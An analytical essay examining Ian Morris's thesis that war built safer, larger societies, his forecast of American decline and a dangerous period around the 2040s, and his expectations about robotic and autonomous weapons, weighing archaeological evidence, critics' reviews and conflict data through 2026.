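# Ian Morris's War! What Is It Good For? on robot warfare, American decline and the merging of humans and machines

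## How Morris argues that war made the world safer

*War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), by Ian Morris, a British archaeologist and historian who teaches at Stanford University, covers some fifteen thousand years of fighting. Morris concludes that war has, over the long run, made people less likely to die by violence, because it created large states whose governments stopped their own subjects from killing each other. Five of the seven chapters cover the history, from ancient Rome to the 1980s, and one covers chimpanzees and the biology of aggression. The last chapter, "The Last Best Hope of Earth", starts from American supremacy in 1989 and forecasts that American power will fade, robots will take over the fighting and, if humanity survives those decades, the merging of people with machines may end war. This forecast extends the mechanism Morris finds in the past, so it is open to the same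 doubts.

In *War, What Is It Good For?*, an extract adapted from the book, Morris makes four claims. The first is that by fighting wars, people created larger, better organized societies, which reduced their members' risk of dying violently. The second is that war is the worst imaginable way to create such societies, but "pretty much the only way humans have found". The third is that the larger societies also made people richer over time. The fourth is that war has now become so destructive that it is making itself obsolete.

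### From farming to the globocop

In *The Evolution of War*, an article that preceded the book, Morris (2012) points out that foragers who lost a fight could usually move away and start again, but farmers who moved lost their cleared fields, irrigation systems and terraces. As farming fed more people, there was also less empty land to move to. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro called this circumscription, and the sociologist Michael Mann called it caging. It began in what Morris calls the lucky latitudes, a belt between roughly 20 and 35 degrees north in the Old World (with a counterpart in Mexico and the Andes) where domesticable plants and animals were most common. There the winners of wars began to absorb the losers. The first cities and central governments appeared around 3500 BCE in what is now southern Iraq and southwestern Iran, about four thousand years after people in the region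 domesticated plants and animals.

Rulers who absorbed a defeated people wanted taxes and soldiers from them, and peasants who burned down each other's farms were a poor source of either. So rulers cracked down on private killing for their own benefit, and Morris treats the safety of their subjects as an unintended consequence. He calls a government strong enough to do this a Leviathan, a term he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Rivalry between Leviathans kept the process going, as fortifications, bronze weapons, military discipline, chariots and massed infantry with iron arms spread from state to state. Morris thinks these advances did not simply cancel out, as they do when foxes and rabbits both evolve to run faster, because each new kind of army needed a stronger government behind it, and stronger governments kept better order at home.

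He calls wars that work this way productive. He is referring to their results over centuries, and grants that the wars themselves involved rape, slaughter and enslavement and were often deadlier than anything in prehistory. Counterproductive wars break large societies into smaller, poorer and more violent ones. His main example is the Eurasian farming belt between about 200 and 1400 CE. By then herders had bred bigger horses, and the steppe, once a barrier, had become a base for raiders. The empires needed frontier armies strong enough to stop the raiders but too weak to overthrow the emperor, and none found a lasting way to maintain that balance. Armies shrank and wars between states killed fewer people, yet Morris believes the overall risk of violent death rose because weak rulers could not keep the peace inside their borders.

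Guns and oceangoing ships ended the deadlock. States used guns to close the steppe to horsemen, and Europeans used ships to conquer most of the planet. This led to what Morris calls a globocop, a state strong enough to deter wars between other states worldwide. Britain was the globocop in the nineteenth century, when it ruled only some of the world but had the navy and the money to make defiance not worthwhile for most governments. The United States has been the globocop since 1989.

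### The Pacifist's Dilemma

To explain why strong government works, Morris borrows a table of payoffs from the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker (2011) relabelled game theory's prisoner's dilemma the Pacifist's Dilemma. Two parties each choose whether to keep the peace or attack. The numbers below, which Pinker chose arbitrarily, are the payoffs to one party. Only their order matters to the basic dilemma.

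| Own choice | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 5 | −100 |
| Attack | 10 | −50 |
| Attack, with a government penalty of 15 | −5 | −65 |

Without a government, attacking is the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Against a peaceful neighbour it gains 10 points instead of 5, and against an aggressive one it limits the loss to 50 instead of 100. Both sides reason this way, so both attack, and each loses 50 when each could have gained 5. A Leviathan, or strong government, changes this by fining aggressors three times the 5 extra points they would gain by attacking. Attacking a peaceful neighbour then yields −5 instead of 10, which is worse than the 5 from peace.

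Any fine above 5 is enough to make peace the best answer to a peaceful neighbour. But with a fine of 15, someone who fights an aggressor loses 65 points, while someone who stays peaceful loses 100, so people who expect an attack will go on arming. Only a fine above 50 would make peace the better choice in every case. A government whose fine falls between 5 and 50 therefore has to persuade people that their neighbours fear it too, and Pinker does argue that the presence of a referee weakens the urge to strike first. He adds that the penalty must fall only on aggressors. If a tyrant takes 15 points from everyone, attacking a peaceful neighbour scores −5 and staying peaceful scores −10, so the penalty doesn't deter attacks.

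Pinker and Morris disagree about what changed the payoffs. Pinker's explanation has twenty elements, including commerce and the growing influence of women. Morris reduces them to one, arguing that war made Leviathans and that the institutional and psychological changes followed. He adds that if the payoffs keep shifting, violence may eventually become almost never profitable, and the hope in his last chapter rests on that possibility.

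### How good are the death rates?

Morris needs numbers to show that all this happened. He gave a set in 2012 and repeated most of it in *War! What is it Good For?* (Morris 2024), a lecture delivered on the eightieth anniversary of D-Day.

| Period | Share of people dying violently, 2012 article | 2024 lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Stone Age societies | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Ancient empires | 2–5% | 2.5–5% |
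| Eurasian farming belt, 200–1400 CE | 5–10% | roughly double the ancient rate |
| Twentieth century | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Since 2000 | well under 1% | well under 1% |

Wars, genocides and famines caused by governments killed between 100 and 200 million people in the twentieth century. About 10 billion people were alive at some point in the century, so 1 to 2 percent of them died this way, a tenth of the Stone Age rate.

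Dividing the toll by 10 billion lives understates the twentieth century's rate of violent death, because some 6 billion of those people were still alive in 2000. Prehistoric cemeteries contain only completed lives, so a closer comparison uses the roughly 4 billion people who died during the century, which raises the rate to between 2.5 and 5 percent. That is still far below the prehistoric 10 to 20 percent, but it is about what Morris estimates for the Roman and Han empires. His claim that the modern world is safer than the ancient one therefore looks much weaker for the twentieth century than for the years since. The toll does, however, include famine deaths, which inflates the modern rate by comparison because skeletons cannot show who starved after a raid.

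The economist John Quiggin, responding to a newspaper article by Morris without having read the book, observes in *No true war is bad?* (John Q, 2019) that if a nuclear war had killed billions, nobody would be publishing articles about the decline of violence. Morris partly concedes the point. He opens his book with the false alarm of September 1983, when Soviet computers reported an American missile attack, and estimates that a war that night could have killed a billion people. Measured against the same population Morris uses, those deaths would have added ten percentage points to the century's rate of violent death, so the low actual rate is a poor guide to the risks people ran.

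Morris's argument depends most on the Stone Age figure, which is less well supported. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *What War Is Good For* (2014), he explained that the figure comes from anthropologists, who found that 10 to 20 percent of people died violently in the last surviving Stone Age societies, and from archaeologists, who suggest similar rates for prehistory. The archaeological support was thin. The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson noted in *Pinker's List* (2013) that the best-known graph of prehistoric war deaths, by Lawrence Keeley, covers nine cases.

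Larger samples now available suggest lower rates of violent death. In *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe*, Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues (2023) assembled data on 2,363 individuals from Neolithic Europe. Averaged across six regions, about 11 percent had head injuries and about 3 percent had fatal ones. Bones undercount violence because many wounds leave no mark on them. Only about a third of arrow wounds strike bone, and *Bioarchaeology and evidence of violence*, a study of a communal grave in South Africa, cites a finding that only 68 percent of victims in modern fatal assaults have any skeletal injury. Doubling the European rate of fatal head injuries to allow for this gives around 6.5 percent, which is still below Morris's range.

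These were farmers, and the European hunter-gatherers before them seem to have been less violent, though Fibiger and colleagues warn that the older burials are scarce and badly preserved. Such a rise would be expected from caging, which is supposed to make farmers fight harder. If so, early states may have been reducing violence that farming had increased, and the long decline started from a peak. The pattern was different in northern Chile. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* discusses remains from communities there that stayed small for ten thousand years and were violent throughout, which the study links to their lack of central government.

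The closest thing to a direct test of Morris's argument comes from the Middle East, where states began. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, recorded weapon wounds and head injuries, fatal or not, on 3,539 skeletons. Violence peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BCE, as the first cities and weak proto-states formed. It fell until about 1500 BCE, while kingdoms acquired law codes, courts and administrators, which closely fits his argument. It then rose again and was high in the Iron Age, the time of Assyria and the mass iron-armed infantry that he counts among the great productive innovations. The data stop at 400 BCE, before the Roman and Han empires, so his estimate for those empires remains untested. Baten and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from the pattern.

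Morris acknowledges that his middle figures are uncertain. In 2012 he introduced the ancient estimate as "My guess", and in 2024 he called the evidence impressionistic, since it consists of damaged skeletons, fortifications and literary accounts and leaves plenty of room for argument. In *What War is Good For*, the military historian van Creveld (2014) considers the figures too uncertain to show that violence had fallen back to Roman levels by 1700. He also complains that some of the book's data cannot be checked because Morris uses notes only for quotations.

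### Did war build the large societies?

Even if violence fell as states grew, war may have accompanied that growth without causing it. The Times Higher Education reviewer admired the book's range but criticized its habit of "using concurrence to demonstrate cause" and thought it relied too heavily on a single cause.

*Blood and Leviathan*, a review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, takes this objection further. Morris seems to call wars productive whenever they ended in strong states. If so, the claim that productive war builds states is true by definition, and some other factor must decide which wars turn out well. For the Middle Ages, Morris points to steppe horsemen, but the review gives two cases where the dates do not fit. Western Europe suffered no major nomad invasion between 955 and 1240, yet it stayed fragmented. China under the Tang and Song dynasties had large, lasting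 and inventive states in the middle of the supposedly counterproductive age. Van Creveld makes the same objection about China, and Morris himself had written in 2012 that Song China was in many ways comparable to Rome. The review proposes that innovation drives development and that, until about 1720, population growth kept pushing societies up against the limits of their food and land, whether or not raiders attacked.

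Morris's best reply is to compare periods. In the 2024 lecture, he said that most theories of declining violence generalize from the last five hundred years in Europe, when everything improved together, which makes causes hard to isolate. Over ten thousand years, he argued, violence fell as empires grew, rose as they broke up, and fell again as the world became more integrated. He concedes that this does not prove his case. The argument depends mostly on the rise in violence after the empires broke up, but he had to guess the violence figures for both the ancient empires and the centuries after them.

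Independent research supports the first half of Morris's argument, that war created larger societies. Peter Turchin, who had suggested that Morris write the 2012 article, and his colleagues tested 17 possible causes of social complexity against a global historical database in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). The best-fitting model combined rising agricultural productivity with the spread of military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. This evidence suggests that war, along with farming, was a real cause of large societies. The model did not test whether those societies then made their members safer.

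Quiggin doubts that the trend toward larger societies continued. Two or three dozen states now occupy the territory of the Roman Empire, and the one large union among them, the European Union, came out of a determination to avoid war. He accuses Morris of dismissing the wars that don't fit the pattern as not true wars. Morris can answer the point about the number of states with his idea of the globocop. He argues that since the eighteenth century, naval power and trade have joined societies together without a common government. On this view the trend continues, but only if "larger society" is defined more loosely.

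The European Union is a harder case for Morris, as he knows, because no one forced France or Germany to join it by conquest. In *Each Age Gets the Bloodshed it Needs*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Morris (2016) asked the audience to vote on whether the Union had really formed without war or the threat of it. Eight years later he named it among the bodies that struggle to make members give up the right to use force. Van Creveld notes in passing that Western Europe has lived under the American globocop since 1945, and American protection may well have made the Union possible.

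## Why Morris expected danger as American power declined

A peace kept by a globocop can last only as long as the globocop's power. Britain lost that power in the decades before 1914, and Morris believes the United States is losing it in much the same way.

### The British precedent

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was the world's only industrialized economy. It made its money by exporting goods and services, so it needed foreigners rich enough to buy them. *In The Long Run, Wars Make Us Safer and Richer* (Morris, 2014) describes the result as an economic triumph and a strategic disaster. British capital and expertise helped turn Germany and the United States into industrial giants by the 1870s, and the richer they became, the harder it was for Britain to deter them.

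Morris (2019) gives the growth figures behind the comparison in *E.G. Keogh Oration 2019*, a set of lectures to the Australian Army. Between 1815 and 1914, Britain's GDP grew six-fold, Germany's nine-fold and America's more than forty-fold. Between 1988 and 2018, America's GDP doubled, while China's grew 6.5-fold. In both periods, the country that policed the trading system grew more slowly than its main trading partners.

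Growth multiples exaggerate the gains of countries that start small, so the size of the economies matters too. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the British economy was almost three times as large as the American one in 1820 but less than half as large in 1913, when Germany's had also narrowly overtaken it. For 2008, the last year on Morris's second lecture chart, Maddison estimated that China's economy was more than nine-tenths the size of America's.

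In 2012 Morris thought that China's GDP would probably overtake America's in the 2020s. Whether it has depends on how the currencies are converted. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, China accounts for 20 percent of world output and the United States for 15 percent, according to International Monetary Fund figures for 2026 cited in Common Dreams' *RIP US Empire*. At market exchange rates the American economy is still larger, at roughly $30 trillion to China's $19 trillion in 2025. The adjusted figures are arguably the better guide to how many ships and soldiers a country can pay for at home. Market rates are a better guide to what it can buy and lend abroad, which also matters because Britain policed the world with its banks as well as its navy.

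Morris does not think better policy could stop the shift. In his account, ocean-going ships turned the Atlantic from a barrier into a highway and made Britain the centre of the world economy, and later improvements in transport did the same for the Pacific and East Asia. If China's growth stalled, he told the Australians, other parts of East or South Asia would take its place, as China did when Japan stagnated in the 1990s. He expected the United States to stay at the centre of the global order for another generation and quite possibly two, but probably not three. The danger comes earlier, because rivals may act as soon as they think the globocop is weakening.

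### The most dangerous forty years

The conclusion of the 2012 article described two contradictory trends and left open whether they would lead to a great war. The first was that great powers had kept turning to less destructive forms of rivalry. When nuclear weapons ruled out a war of conquest between the superpowers, they competed through living standards instead, and the United States won. Morris thought this trend might continue until the world became a single society without going through a total war. The second trend was that a successful order changes the conditions it depends on. By the 1870s governments faced new economic giants, expensive new weapons and rivals who could mobilize mass armies quickly, so they had more room to gamble and more reason to fear waiting. Morris noted that Germany was not seeking a war with Britain in the 1910s, but that in such an uncertain world one terrorist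 with a pistol was enough to start one.

By the time of the book, Morris was stressing the danger. *Why They Fought*, a review in *Foreign Affairs*, quotes his warning that if the forty years from the 2010s to the 2050s unfold like those from the 1870s to the 1910s, "they will be the most dangerous in history". In 2019 he explained that Chinese leaders in the 2040s might conclude, as Germany's had in the 1910s, that war was no longer their worst option. The world would then have politics as unstable as those before 1914 and weapons worse than those of the Cold War.

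The forty years have no fixed starting point. A question in Morris's 2016 lecture compared the British breakdown with an American one between the 2000s and the 2040s. The book put the period a decade later, and "the next 40 years" in the 2019 address run to about 2060. Without a fixed start, the warning is hard to refute, because a peaceful decade can always count as part of the lead-up to the crisis.

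Morris thought a great war was more likely to start in the Middle East than with a direct Chinese attack. According to Jablow's newspaper review, *The upside of war*, the last chapter treats a surprise attack in space or cyberspace as less likely to start a third world war than a local nuclear war in the Middle East that draws in outside powers, as a Balkan quarrel did in 1914. In *Once and Future Warfare*, a list of questions he posed shortly before publication, Morris wrote that there were nine nuclear powers, and that if Iran became the tenth, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seemed likely to follow. Deterrence would then have to work among many governments at once, and perhaps against terrorists too. In 2019 he added that nuclear proliferation was moving fastest in the region that combined the worst effects of climate change with some of the least stable governments.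 He also thought the United States and China were more likely to manage their rivalry without all-out war than Russia was to manage its decline without using nuclear weapons.

Morris advised Washington to remain the globocop for as long as possible. He told the Australian Army that everyone should help to preserve a stable order under a competent globocop, which "inevitably means the United States". Jablow reports that the book also advises America not to exhaust itself in wars outside its vital interests. This is hard to combine with being the globocop, because fighting only for its vital interests would give rivals elsewhere less to fear, but intervening everywhere would exhaust the country sooner.

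Morris accepted that no policy could preserve American power forever, but he wanted it to last until new technology removed the reasons for fighting. *Reason*'s reviewer argues that this plan could defeat itself. Competition between European states drove the innovation of recent centuries, the reviewer says, so a single dominant power might slow down the technologies Morris is waiting for. The reviewer would prefer a decentralized world, perhaps one of city-regions.

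### Does a globocop keep the peace?

Some critics think American power causes much of the disorder that Morris wants it to prevent. *War Is Good for Us, Dumb New Book Claims*, a review from the anti-war group World BEYOND War, attacks the idea of the United States as the world's policeman. Australian Book Review observes more mildly that the most active of the major powers keeps attracting enemies. Morris himself wrote in 2012 that wars between states had almost disappeared since the Soviet collapse, except when the United States decided to wage one. The wars in which American forces helped to overthrow the governments of Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya look counterproductive by Morris's own standard, because all three countries are on van Creveld's list of places where war remains as widespread as ever.

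Morris answered a broader version of this point in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris 2022, *#134*). He compared productive war to President Truman's supposed remark that a great president is right 51 percent of the time. Even in a productive age, he thinks, many wars break states up, but slightly more build them. This may be true of the distant past, but it gives a government little help in deciding whether to invade, because only later generations can tell which kind of war it was.

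Nuclear weapons are another possible explanation for the long peace between the great powers. Prospect's *Book review* (2014) credits them alone with preventing a third world war, and van Creveld also gives them much of the credit for the decline of large conventional wars between states. If this is right, American decline matters less than Morris fears, since the weapons will remain after American supremacy ends.

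Morris grants much of this. When Wiblin asked whether productive wars can still occur, he replied that nuclear weapons had made a major war potentially existential. But rivals still look for ways to get what they want without using nuclear weapons, and each confrontation carries a small risk of catastrophe. He compared that risk to rolling 27 sixes with 27 dice, and said that only 24 sixes are needed now, as the United States becomes less able and less willing to assert itself. If that means throwing 24 dice, catastrophe is 216 times likelier on each throw but still extremely improbable. The numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain how Morris could worry about the coming decades and still tell Wiblin and Harris that he was "reasonably optimistic" about avoiding a major war in the foreseeable future. He said he would be horribly surprised if the war in Ukraine became a larger nuclear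 conflict.

Trade is another possible explanation for peace. In 1910 the journalist Norman Angell announced in *The Great Illusion* that war had made itself obsolete, and many politicians praised the book. Morris points out that the same men went to war four years later. He also denies that trade is a separate explanation, because he thinks free trade flourished only when a globocop kept the sea lanes open. The events of 1914 show that trade is not enough to prevent war, but they don't show whether it makes war less likely.

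*Why They Fought* raises a more damaging problem for the analogy by arguing that nineteenth-century Britain secured the seas but stayed aloof from continental Europe, where a balance of power among the major states kept the peace. If so, Britain's decline cannot by itself explain why that peace collapsed. Morris maintains that few governments dared to wage war without British approval. Yet he says in his 2012 article that wars fought between 1861 and 1871 helped make the United States and Germany real rivals, and British power was near its height in those years. The review puts more hope in the spread of democracy and changed attitudes to war, and considers a democratic China more likely to bring peace than a technological transformation of humanity.

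### One case or many?

The *Financial Times* columnist Gideon Rachman suggested in 2015 that British historians in America, Morris among them, might be projecting the fate of their own empire onto the United States. Morris was already wary of single parallels, and earlier that year had complained of forecasters "trapped in an eternal 1938", who see a Hitler or a Chamberlain in every leader (Morris, 2015). In *The Decline and Fall of Empires* (2015), a column for the forecasting company Stratfor, he replied to Rachman that his case rested on five thousand years of states and empires, all of which had eventually declined, so anyone who expects the United States to be the exception would need very strong evidence.

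That is a good reason to expect American decline, but Morris relies mainly on 1914 for his separate prediction of a world war. Even Britain's decline supports that prediction only in part, because the rival that grew fastest, the United States, overtook Britain without fighting it and then became its ally. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that the struggles of 1914 to 1989 were in a sense a contest between Britain and America, with the violence directed at other people. That is an odd way to describe two allies, and in saying it Morris concedes that the new globocop did not have to defeat the old one in battle. The Soviet Union also lost its empire in 1989 without a war between the great powers.

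### Wars since 2014

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) keeps the standard count of armed conflicts, which includes any conflict involving a state in which fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. Conflicts between states had long been uncommon, but *UCDP* (2026) reports that their number rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since records began in 1946. The total number of conflicts involving at least one state also reached a record, at 65, and 13 of these killed more than a thousand people each in battle. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo report based on the same data, puts battle deaths in these conflicts at about 153,000 in 2025. There were more battle deaths in the last five years than in the previous twenty.

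This is roughly what one would expect if the globocop were losing power, and Morris read the war in Ukraine partly in this way. He cited the view that the Kremlin had sensed since the early 2010s that the Americans were less able to police the world. But the total of eight counts the clashes between Thailand and Cambodia the same as the war between Russia and Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025 and accounted for 62 percent of all battle deaths. PRIO also links several of the eight to a regional conflict in which the United States was involved, which fits the critics' view of American power at least as well as Morris's. The data show who fought and how many died, but not whether a stronger America would have deterred the fighting.

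Organized violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025. Some 76,500 of them died in attacks on civilians, the highest figure since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, mainly because of massacres in Sudan's civil war. About 62 million people die worldwide each year, so organized violence caused roughly 0.4 percent of deaths. UCDP leaves out ordinary murders and most deaths from wartime hunger and disease, so violence's full share of deaths is higher, though probably still below the twentieth century's 2.5 to 5 percent. Wars have become more frequent and deadlier since Morris wrote, but violence would have to increase far more to return to twentieth-century rates.

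Events in the Middle East have come closest to following the route he described. Israel and Iran fought in 2025, and in 2026 the United States went to war with Iran. In *What Will the World Look Like After Pax Americana?*, written during that war, the historian Alfred McCoy argues that American military power can no longer subdue even a mid-sized state. An outside power has joined a regional war, as Morris feared, but without the nuclear exchange he expected to draw it in. His advice does not settle whether the United States should have fought, because he wanted a globocop to do things like stop Iran from becoming the tenth nuclear power, but he also warned that long, inconclusive wars like this one would wear it out.

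## What Morris expected from robots and computers in war

Morris expects the 2040s to be dangerous partly because rivals will have caught up with the United States and partly because robots will be changing how armies fight.

### From guided bombs to robots

A revolution in military affairs is a change in weapons that transforms how armies fight. The phrase usually refers to the sensors, computers and guided bombs that the United States used in the Gulf War of 1991, but Morris uses it more broadly. In his Australian lectures, he counted chariots in the Middle East in the second millennium BC, cavalry in medieval Europe and, arguably, air forces since 1940. Each so dominated the battlefield that the side with the advantage in it could more or less count on winning.

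In questions he posed before the book came out, Morris described the latest revolution in warfare. He wrote that computerized bombs and missiles had become much more accurate since 1991, and that this had reduced civilian casualties. Remotely piloted drones took the process further, because their operators could attack from far away from the battlefield. Morris reported, without giving figures, that supporters of the American drone campaigns credited them with holding down al Qaeda in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen with far fewer deaths than other weapons would have caused.

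Morris thinks the United States has been more dominant since 1989 than Britain ever was, and in his 2024 lecture he said it could deliver violence on a scale nobody had managed before. In the lecture he attributed America's position to its wealth, its navy and its place in world trade, and did not single out precision weapons.

In the extract from the book, Morris says that on current trends "robots will begin taking over our fighting in the 2040s". The list of questions goes further and cites many experts as suggesting that by the 2040s wealthy countries will have fully robotic weapon systems and will no longer need to risk human lives on the battlefield. There is a large difference between starting to replace soldiers and having finished, which matters when checking the forecast's date.

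Morris did not expect bloodless wars in either version. George Friedman, the founder of Stratfor, had predicted something close to that in *The Next 100 Years* (2009). In his scenario, war opens with a short struggle in space and cyberspace, as each side tries to blind the other. Largely autonomous armies, navies and air forces then fight, and the side with better information wins. The loser gives up quickly, because its people have no defence left against nuclear or biological blackmail. Morris told the Australians that this was probably too optimistic. In past wars, the side that won the chariot, cavalry or air battle often went on to use those forces to massacre the people left defenceless. He thought it more likely that cyber, robotic, chemical and nuclear attacks would come all at once, in a war bloodier than either world war.

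By 2019 Morris was also considering a third possibility, that battle would stop mattering much. Few battles between states have been decisive since 1945, because the great powers settled even the wars of 1967 and Vietnam with the risk of nuclear war in mind. New cyber and space weapons might simply give governments more ways to put pressure on each other without risking a decisive fight. He did not choose between the three possibilities.

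### Why the coincidence matters

In the extract, Morris compares the 2040s with the 1910s, when a weakening globocop coincided with dreadnoughts, machine guns, aircraft, quick-firing artillery and the internal combustion engine. He says this combination ended a century of smaller wars. The new machines help to explain why the First World War killed so many people, but it is less clear that they helped to start it. Morris himself later gave them a smaller part even in the killing. In 2019 he blamed the stalemate on the western front less on machine guns than on the size of the armies, which had grown so large that generals could not tell where their own troops had broken through.

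Morris gives a better reason to fear new weapons in his discussion of nuclear forces. He borrows the political scientist Paul Bracken's idea of a Second Nuclear Age, with more nuclear powers than in the Cold War, smaller arsenals and few agreed rules. A small arsenal is easier to destroy in a surprise attack, so a government might hope to disarm its neighbour by striking first, and the neighbour, knowing this, might strike first instead. Morris thinks that missile defences and American guarantees have so far kept this danger under control. If those guarantees lose credibility in the 2030s and after, he writes, pre-emptive attacks may start to make sense.

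Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, takes a more general argument about shifts in power from bargaining theory. War is wasteful, so two governments would normally both do better by agreeing at the start to the terms they would reach after fighting. But a rising power cannot be trusted to keep such an agreement once it is stronger, so a declining power may prefer war today to a worse settlement later.

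An invented example shows how the damage from war affects whether a declining state should attack early. Suppose the state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 40 percent chance in twenty years, and that war would do each side damage equal to a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. Attacking now is worth 60 percent of the prize to the declining state, after subtracting the damage. If it waits, its rival could expect to gain 50 percent by fighting and so would accept no less in a settlement, which leaves the declining state at most 50. It therefore does better by attacking now. If the damage to each side is a fifth of the prize instead, attacking now is worth only 50, while waiting could leave the state with as much as 60. A declining state does better by attacking early when the expected fall in its chance of winning is greater than the two sides'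 combined damage as a share of the prize.

Robots could therefore make war more likely in two ways, by shifting the balance of power faster and by making war cheaper. By the same reasoning, a rising power should usually wait, since its position is improving. This sits uneasily with Morris's expectation that the challenge in the 2040s will come from China. But if China gained a lead in robotic forces and others were sure to catch up within a few years, it would have a reason to use that lead while it lasted.

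### Taking people out of the decision

Armies were delegating decisions long before they had computers. When German generals lost track of their enormous armies in the First World War, they adopted "mission tactics", in which commanders set the goal and small squads worked out how to reach it. Morris sees a computerized battlefield as in some ways the logical endpoint of this approach. He is thinking of highly educated soldiers with good information, but the same pressure to delegate can also lead armies to give decisions to machines instead of soldiers.

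A person flies a remotely controlled drone and decides when to fire. A supervised weapon finds and tracks targets by itself, and a person approves each attack or has a chance to stop it. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks its target with no further human decision. *The future of war is the future of society*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, points out an economic cause of the move away from remote control. Skilled operators are scarce, which limits how many drones an army can use at once. Drones that steer themselves remove that limit, and they need no radio link for the enemy to jam.

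Another problem with supervision is speed. In 2023, the United States was spending about $2 billion a year on research into autonomous systems. A *Big Think* article that year said the reasons for building them were that they decide much faster than people and never get tired. If a person needs ten seconds to check a target and the enemy's machine needs one, the side that insists on checking may lose its weapons before it can use them. Each government might prefer that everyone checked, but none wants to be the only one doing it. According to the article, though, it would be some time before AI made strategic decisions. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, published by the US Marine Corps University in 2023, looks further ahead to a battlefield where people can neither think fast enough nor survive, although human populations might still be among the targets.

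Morris (2014), in *War*, the British edition, opens with the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the deputy chief for combat algorithms at the Soviet early-warning centre. A little after midnight, the system reported a missile launch from Montana. The computers checked their data and reported the launch again, now with high reliability. Petrov was supposed to test for malfunctions, but there was no time. He reasoned that a real American attack would begin with about a thousand missiles, since a single one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate, and he told the duty officer that it was a false alarm. Then the screen showed more launches, and the computer automatically sent a warning of a missile attack up the chain of command. Petrov, whose legs had given way in fear, said that this was a false alarm too, and the message went no further. His superiors reprimanded him for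 untidy paperwork and for not following protocol.

Petrov's story is directly relevant to autonomous weapons, but Morris does not make the connection in the introduction or the extract, though the extract gets from Petrov to robots within a few pages. He uses the story to show how easily a billion people might have died, and how mad it was for their survival to depend on "shoddy engineering and the snap judgments of computer programmers". He thus counts programmers' judgments among the dangers, although Petrov was the programmer and his judgment prevented the disaster.

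A stricter rule inside the computer would not have caught the false alarm, because the system had already run its own checks and raised its confidence rating. Petrov was right because he knew something about American strategy that the sensors could not measure. He had also helped write the software, so he was better placed to doubt it than someone supervising a system bought from a contractor. He had minutes to decide, while the supervisor of a drone swarm may have only seconds.

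The comparison is limited because a mistaken drone strike kills far fewer people than a mistaken nuclear launch, and a human supervisor can also make a bad decision that a machine would have avoided. It applies best to the kind of war Morris feared in 2019, in which robotic and nuclear attacks happen together and an error in one system could set off the other. The danger in such a war comes from governments giving up the chance to intervene. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Morris found it hard to imagine that intelligent machines would want to use violence against people.

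### Would robots make war cheaper?

Morris asked whether a fully mechanized war without human casualties would still be war. Gartzke answers that such a war would have to start harming people again, because war settles disputes by hurting people or threatening to.

Gartzke illustrates this with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight a simulated war. A computer calculates the casualties, and the citizens it lists as dead walk into disintegration booths. Such a war would show how much each side was willing to suffer, but not which had the stronger forces. A war between robots would instead reveal whose machines were better, but it would reveal little about how much either society would endure unless the machines were very expensive compared with what was at stake. A government that had lost only machines might still refuse to give in. Gartzke concludes that automated conflicts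 will be more frequent and less decisive, and that armies will be more tempted to attack civilians, since that is where they can still inflict unbearable losses. He adds that the modern decline in wars over territory may reverse.

This contradicts Friedman, who expects people to surrender once their machines have lost. It is closer to Morris's history of victorious chariots and cavalry, but it is a bigger problem for his larger argument. Morris thinks violence declined because governments gave people more to lose by using it. A weapon that lets a government attack without risking its own soldiers gives that government less to lose, and a globocop could fully offset that only if it was willing to punish even small attacks.

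Gartzke's conclusions depend on robots being cheap. In 2019 he noted that they were still costly and that human judgment remained necessary in battle. Noahpinion thinks drones are now much cheaper than soldiers and large crewed vehicles, and expects them first to supplement and then to replace every crewed weapon, including infantry. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, is more sceptical. It accepts that better unmanned weapons are worth pursuing, but warns governments not to use them as a reason to cut the number of soldiers. Governments that do may adopt unrealistic strategies in peacetime and then be shocked by what a war costs.

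Both sides of this dispute could turn out to be right. Leaders decide whether to go to war based on the losses they expect. If they believe robots will be destroyed in place of people, they may start more wars, even if that belief is false.

### The forecast so far

The first steps already seem to have come before the date Morris gave. In 2024 he told his audience about an aircraft that had landed itself on a carrier deck ten years before, but landing doesn't involve choosing whom to kill. Ukraine has since experimented with autonomous drone swarms. In August 2026, *The New York Times* reported that a Russian drone guided entirely by an experimental AI system had killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia (*NYT*, Meduza 2026). The system ran on a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia.

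One experimental drone does not mean that robots have taken over the fighting, and the heavy death toll in Ukraine shows that many people are still on the battlefield. The more ambitious forecast, that wealthy countries will no longer need to risk soldiers' lives, may or may not come true in the 2040s. But Morris's warning depends on autonomous weapons arriving at about the same time as the loss of American control, and their early arrival weakens that coincidence. Governments will have had perhaps two decades to get used to these weapons before the date he gave for that loss. That could give them time to agree on limits, or it could mean that the dangerous period has already begun.

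Morris's claim that better guidance reduced civilian casualties is plausible for any single strike on a given target, but that does not necessarily mean fewer civilians die overall. If each strike kills half as many bystanders but a government orders three times as many strikes, the total rises by half. Accuracy also does not protect civilians from an attacker who is aiming at them. It is unclear from the Zaporizhzhia report whether the drone mistook its target or hit what its makers wanted it to hit, and the two cases would call for different remedies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) criticizes automated targeting more broadly, arguing that it treats war as entirely calculable and may put efficiency ahead of what works.

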